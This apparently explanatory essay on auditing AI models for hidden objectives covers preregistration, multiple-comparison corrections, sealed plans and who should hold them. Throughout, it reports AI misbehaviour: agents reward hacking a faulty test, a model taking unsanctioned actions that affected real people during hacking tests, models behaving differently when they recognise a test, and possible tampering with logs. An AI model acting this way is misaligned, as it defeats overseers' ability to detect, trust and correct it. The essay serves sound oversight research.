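### Counting sentences

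Nobody can count candidate objectives the way geneticists count variants, but an auditor could set an upper limit on their number. If each candidate is ten words long and drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, possible candidates, nearly all of them meaningless. A Bonferroni correction for all of them gives a threshold of 5 × 10⁻³². At that threshold, detecting the earlier example's rise from 2% to 6% of replies with 80% power would take roughly 7,500 prompts per arm, about 25 times as many as a single test at 0.05.

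That takes surprisingly few prompts, but it works only if the wording of a candidate fully determines its test. Two auditors could test "favours its developer's products" with different prompts and judges. Testing one chosen candidate on new replies takes far fewer prompts, so the second sample is the part of the genomic approach worth copying.

An auditor's second sample is usually less independent of the first than a geneticist's is, though, so checking an important finding requires a new prompt writer and a new judge as well as new replies from the model.

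### Surprises that no plan covers

A fixed plan works well for a named suspicion, but it can direct attention away from everything else. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. A plan for measuring hacking ability would have specified how to count successful retrievals, and an auditor who looked only at that count would have missed these actions, the most important result. Noticing them requires more open-ended reading, like Bowman's in the saboteur audit.

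Researchers can still report unplanned analyses, but the practical danger is that the planned test uses up the whole budget.

A series of small registered experiments can reduce this danger. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 such experiments, with 20,111 AI agents, on whether cheating spreads between agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass, and instructions not to cheat. An honest agent could fail the test or report it. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

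Before each experiment, Vaid recorded the design, sample size, main outcome, comparisons, analysis code and a predicted range for each result. Vaid used Holm's method to correct for multiple comparisons within each experiment, and dated and explained any change made to a protocol during an experiment.

Vaid could still follow up surprises under the plans. In the second experiment, a third of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. In the next experiment, Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with the sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 working in teams without it. Later, some agents in large networks cheated before any of their neighbours had. Vaid tested two explanations in another experiment. Team size made little difference, but seeing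 six honest teammates fail raised cheating from zero to 14%.

Vaid also improved the measurements between experiments. In the first experiment, 22% of the submissions flagged by the cheating detector were honest. After Vaid revised the detector, under 1% were in the next six experiments. Language models checked every flag and weren't told which condition the submission came from, so the honest submissions flagged in the first experiment didn't count as cheating.

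Registration suited this study because Vaid had a named behaviour, a fairly objective way to detect it and could easily create new agents. But Vaid kept the protocols in the project's own repository and plans to release them only when the article is published. Until then, readers have to trust that the protocols were written before the experiments. Vaid also discloses that the combined estimate across experiments was planned after the individual results were known, though a gap between 4% and 94% hardly depends on such choices.

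Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain this. A model that recognised the task as a test of honesty might also behave this way, and the results don't separate these explanations.

### When the model recognises the test

Developers and governments increasingly report evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. OpenAI says its newer models can often do this, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people oversee AI are weakening. The institute also found that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them, according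 to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, a judge concluded from the model's internal activity that it had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives little information about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. An auditor most needs to know this, because a model that recognises a test and behaves as usual does not harm the audit.

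A model's reaction to being audited is hard to establish. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in their tests, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. Either cause would produce good behaviour under test, so more tests of the same kind can't settle the question.

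Suppose a hidden objective raises a behaviour from 2% to 6% of a model's replies, but the model behaves like one without the objective whenever it recognises that it is being tested. The table shows how this affects a one-sided significance test at the 0.05 level.

| Share of test prompts recognised | Rate the auditor sees | Power with 295 prompts per arm | Prompts per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
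| 0% | 6% | 80% | 295 |
| 50% | 4% | 41% | 900 |
| 90% | 2.4% | 9% | 16,600 |
| 100% | 2% | 5% | No number is enough |

The chance of accusing an innocent model is 5% in every row. Corrections for multiple comparisons limit that chance by requiring stronger evidence, so they can't recover what a model conceals and usually cause more misses. DISCO's guarantee could hold even for a model that recognised every prompt as part of an audit, since each reply would still depend only on its own prompt, but it doesn't cover anything the search failed to find.

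The table assumes that the model recognises each prompt independently. If one writer produces all the prompts, they may share a telltale feature, so the model may recognise all of them or none. If there is a 90% chance that it recognises them all, the power can't exceed about 14.5%, however many prompts the auditor uses. Kaur (2026) makes the general point in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if a model adopts a single strategy once it suspects a test, that strategy limits what all the tests together can reveal.

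A clean audit is weak evidence against a hidden objective if the model might recognise and evade the audit. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, a clean result multiplies the odds of a hidden objective by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. If a model with the objective has an even chance of recognising and evading the whole audit, the factor rises to about 0.61.

Evaluation awareness can also create misleading findings. Suppose prompts that mention work look like ordinary use, while the comparison prompts look like tests. If the model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, mentioning work will seem to cause misbehavior even though it doesn't. The difference will replicate on new prompts of the same two kinds, so held-out data won't expose the mistake.

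Improving a test can help more than lengthening it. Kaur compares a procedure that brings out harm in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones with a benchmark for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 replies from a dangerous model and half as often from a safe one. One clean run of the procedure is as informative as about 4,400 clean replies on the benchmark. An auditor who worries about evaluation awareness should therefore put more resources into realistic scenarios, even if that means running fewer of them.

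Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that current systems still seem relatively bad at concealing misbehaviour from human reviewers, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. But these are only the incidents that people discovered, so they are a selected sample. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

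### When the developer knows the plan

A developer has good reason to read an auditor's published plan, whereas participants in a psychology study are unlikely to read the researcher's. If the developer responds by removing the bias, publishing the plan has done some good. But if the developer trains the model only on the kinds of prompt in the plan, the model may pass the audit and still behave badly elsewhere. This could also happen without any bad intent, because a plan on a public website may end up in the next model's training data. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that it is already hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks.

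Financial auditors have a similar problem, since employees who know the usual checks can plan a fraud to avoid them. The international standard on fraud, ISA 240, requires auditors to be somewhat unpredictable in which procedures they use, when they test and how much they test. They might test accounts that are normally too small to matter, change their sampling method or visit a site unannounced. Examples in the American standard, AS 2401 from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), include counting cash without warning and checking inventory on an unexpected date.

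An auditor can follow a fixed plan and still surprise the client. Someone who decides in March to count the stock at a particular warehouse in June has no forking paths, and the count is still a surprise if nobody at the warehouse knows about it. A model auditor can likewise settle every choice in advance and keep the plan secret.

A surprise audit protects better against interference by the developer than against a reaction by the model. A warehouse manager can't fill empty shelves once the auditor has walked in, but a model can change its behaviour as soon as it receives a prompt that looks like a test. So besides keeping their plans secret from the developer, auditors need prompts that look like ordinary use.

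### Sealing the plan

An auditor can prove that a secret plan existed on a certain date by publishing its hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to write another file that produces the same string. The auditor posts the hash on a public register, runs the test and then releases the plan. Anyone can hash the released file and check that the strings match.

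A developer could guess a short plan by hashing thousands of likely ones, so the auditor should add a long string of random characters to the file before hashing it. A dishonest auditor could also seal 20 plans for 20 false candidates and open only the one that succeeded. At the 0.05 level, this would produce a finding 64% of the time. The register should therefore list every plan the auditor has sealed and a deadline for opening it.

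A hash also doesn't show that the test came after the plan. An auditor could run the test first and then seal a plan that fits the results. To prevent this, the auditor can list a large pool of prompts in the plan and commit to selecting from it with a random number published later, such as a lottery result. The auditor then can't run that exact test before sealing the plan.

Sometimes the standard of proof should be public, such as when a regulator will act on the result and the developer has a right to know the rules. The auditor can then publish the decision rule, including the behaviour, judge, cut-off, sample size and threshold, and seal only the prompts. This protects the audit less than sealing the whole plan, because the developer learns what the auditor suspects. Keeping the prompts secret without sealing them would be worse, since the auditor could rewrite them after seeing some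 replies.

The agent needs no plan during exploration, but software should log each candidate before the agent sends the first prompt to test it. The auditor can then count the candidates the agent tried, including those it abandoned. The agent must not be able to edit this log. Rein recommends treating the systems that record AI behaviour as security-critical, because an AI that misbehaves may tamper with them. If each entry includes the hash of the previous entry, and the auditor regularly publishes the latest hash, nobody can later delete a candidate without leaving a trace.

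### One audit from start to finish

Suppose an outside auditor has two weeks to look for hidden objectives in an assistant. In the first week, an investigator agent searches freely, and the log records 312 candidate objectives. The auditor reads the most striking transcripts, including odd ones that fit no candidate, and chooses four candidates to test.

The auditor then writes a plan. Each candidate gets 500 new prompts with its condition and 500 without, slightly more than the 450 of each needed to detect a rise from 2% to 6% with 80% power after correcting for four tests. A model not used in the exploration writes half of the prompts, and the auditor adapts the rest from real requests that users have agreed to share. The plan fixes the judge, the exclusions and Holm's method at the 0.05 level. It also requires the target's rise to exceed the rise in each of three models from other developers.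 The auditor publishes the plan's hash and then collects 16,000 replies from the four models.

| The target … | Exploration | Confirmation (of 500 each) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| recommends its developer's browser when users mention work | 4% → 16% | 25 → 30 | 0.24 |
| recommends its developer's cloud service when users are choosing for a company | 3% → 14% | 10 → 38 | 0.00002 |
| warns users against switching when they are leaving its developer's service | 2% → 11% | 11 → 28 | 0.003 |
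| criticises a regulation when it affects its developer | 1% → 10% | 15 → 19 | 0.24 |

The second and third candidates pass Holm's method, but the third fails the plan's second requirement because the other developers' models also warned people more often about leaving that service. Their warnings rose by 3 to 5 points, compared with 3.4 for the target, perhaps because the service's export tool is known to lose data. The other models showed almost no rise for the cloud service, the second candidate, so the auditor reports one finding instead of the four that the exploration alone would have suggested.

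The auditor also notices that 26 of the 38 cloud recommendations came from the 250 prompts adapted from real requests, and only 12 from the 250 that a model had written. The target may hold back when a prompt looks artificial, or the two sets of prompts may differ in subject. This comparison wasn't in the plan, so the auditor labels it exploratory and puts it in the next sealed plan.

Finally, the auditor releases the plan and the log. The auditor reports that the target recommends its developer's cloud service more often to people choosing for a company, but doesn't say why. The prompts are now public, so the next audit will need new ones.

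### Alarms that nobody can check

When a candidate fails on new prompts, it may be false, or the model may have noticed the test. Suppose one shortlisted candidate in five is real, and the second test has 80% power at the 0.05 level. A candidate that fails then has a 5% chance of being real. If there is an even chance that the model would conceal a real objective throughout that test, the probability that the failed candidate is real rises to 13%. The auditor may reasonably try a more realistic test, but shouldn't report the candidate as a finding.

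If an auditor blames every failure to find a hidden objective on concealment, no result can prove the auditor wrong. The plan should therefore state what would count as evidence of concealment, such as a behaviour that becomes steadily rarer as the prompts look more like tests. A candidate objective that the model does not have should show no effect, however realistic the prompts are.

The argument for tolerating false alarms is that missing sabotage is worse. This argument becomes stronger when models conceal their behaviour, because audits then miss sabotage more often. If the model recognises half the prompts in the earlier table, raising the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.20 increases the power with 295 prompts per arm from 41% to 72%. But false alarms become four times as common, and the power is still only about 30% if the model recognises 90% of the prompts.

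The extra alarms are worth it only if someone can check them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed some transcripts, one of which contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

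A person would need about 77 working years to spend one minute on each flagged transcript. The search was feasible because an AI could do the checking and the transcripts contained direct evidence of what the model had accessed. A suspicion that a model secretly wants influence is harder to check, because perhaps no single transcript can settle it and the model may recognise any new test. If someone publishes such an alarm, the developer cannot refute it and others cannot act on it.

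### Who should hold the plan

When a developer audits its own model, a sealed plan shows that the auditors chose their analysis before seeing the results, but the people who train the model may still know the plan. The developer could keep the plan within a separate audit team, though outsiders would have to trust that the separation was real.

METR's recent work with Anthropic shows how much an outside evaluation depends on the terms the evaluator is given. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, based their October review for METR entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were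 limited, but it thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment.

Someone who sees only a finished report can judge whether its evidence supports its conclusion, but can't see which analyses the developer tried and left out. If Anthropic had given METR its analysis plans before running the tests, METR could have compared them with the report. A developer could also use its veto to stop the evaluator from opening a sealed plan if the result was embarrassing. If the plan's hash were on a public register, anyone could at least see that the plan had not been opened.

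Outside evaluators have since gained more access. 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) that in October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. But Anthropic can redact confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and share its main conclusions about risk.

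Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent enough for this role. Some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, it shares a building with some of them, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. A sealed plan makes some of this matter less, because whoever holds the plan can't alter it unnoticed. But a friendly evaluator could still write an undemanding plan or choose unrealistic prompts.

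The best arrangement is probably to divide the work. The developer's own team can do most of the exploration, since it has the most access. An outside evaluator then chooses which candidates to confirm, writes the prompts and seals the plan, and a public body keeps the register. The developer agrees beforehand that it can't stop the sealed plan from being opened, except to withhold prompts that would be dangerous to publish. The developer should also publish a hash of the model's weights before the test, so that the evaluator can check that the released model is the one it tested.
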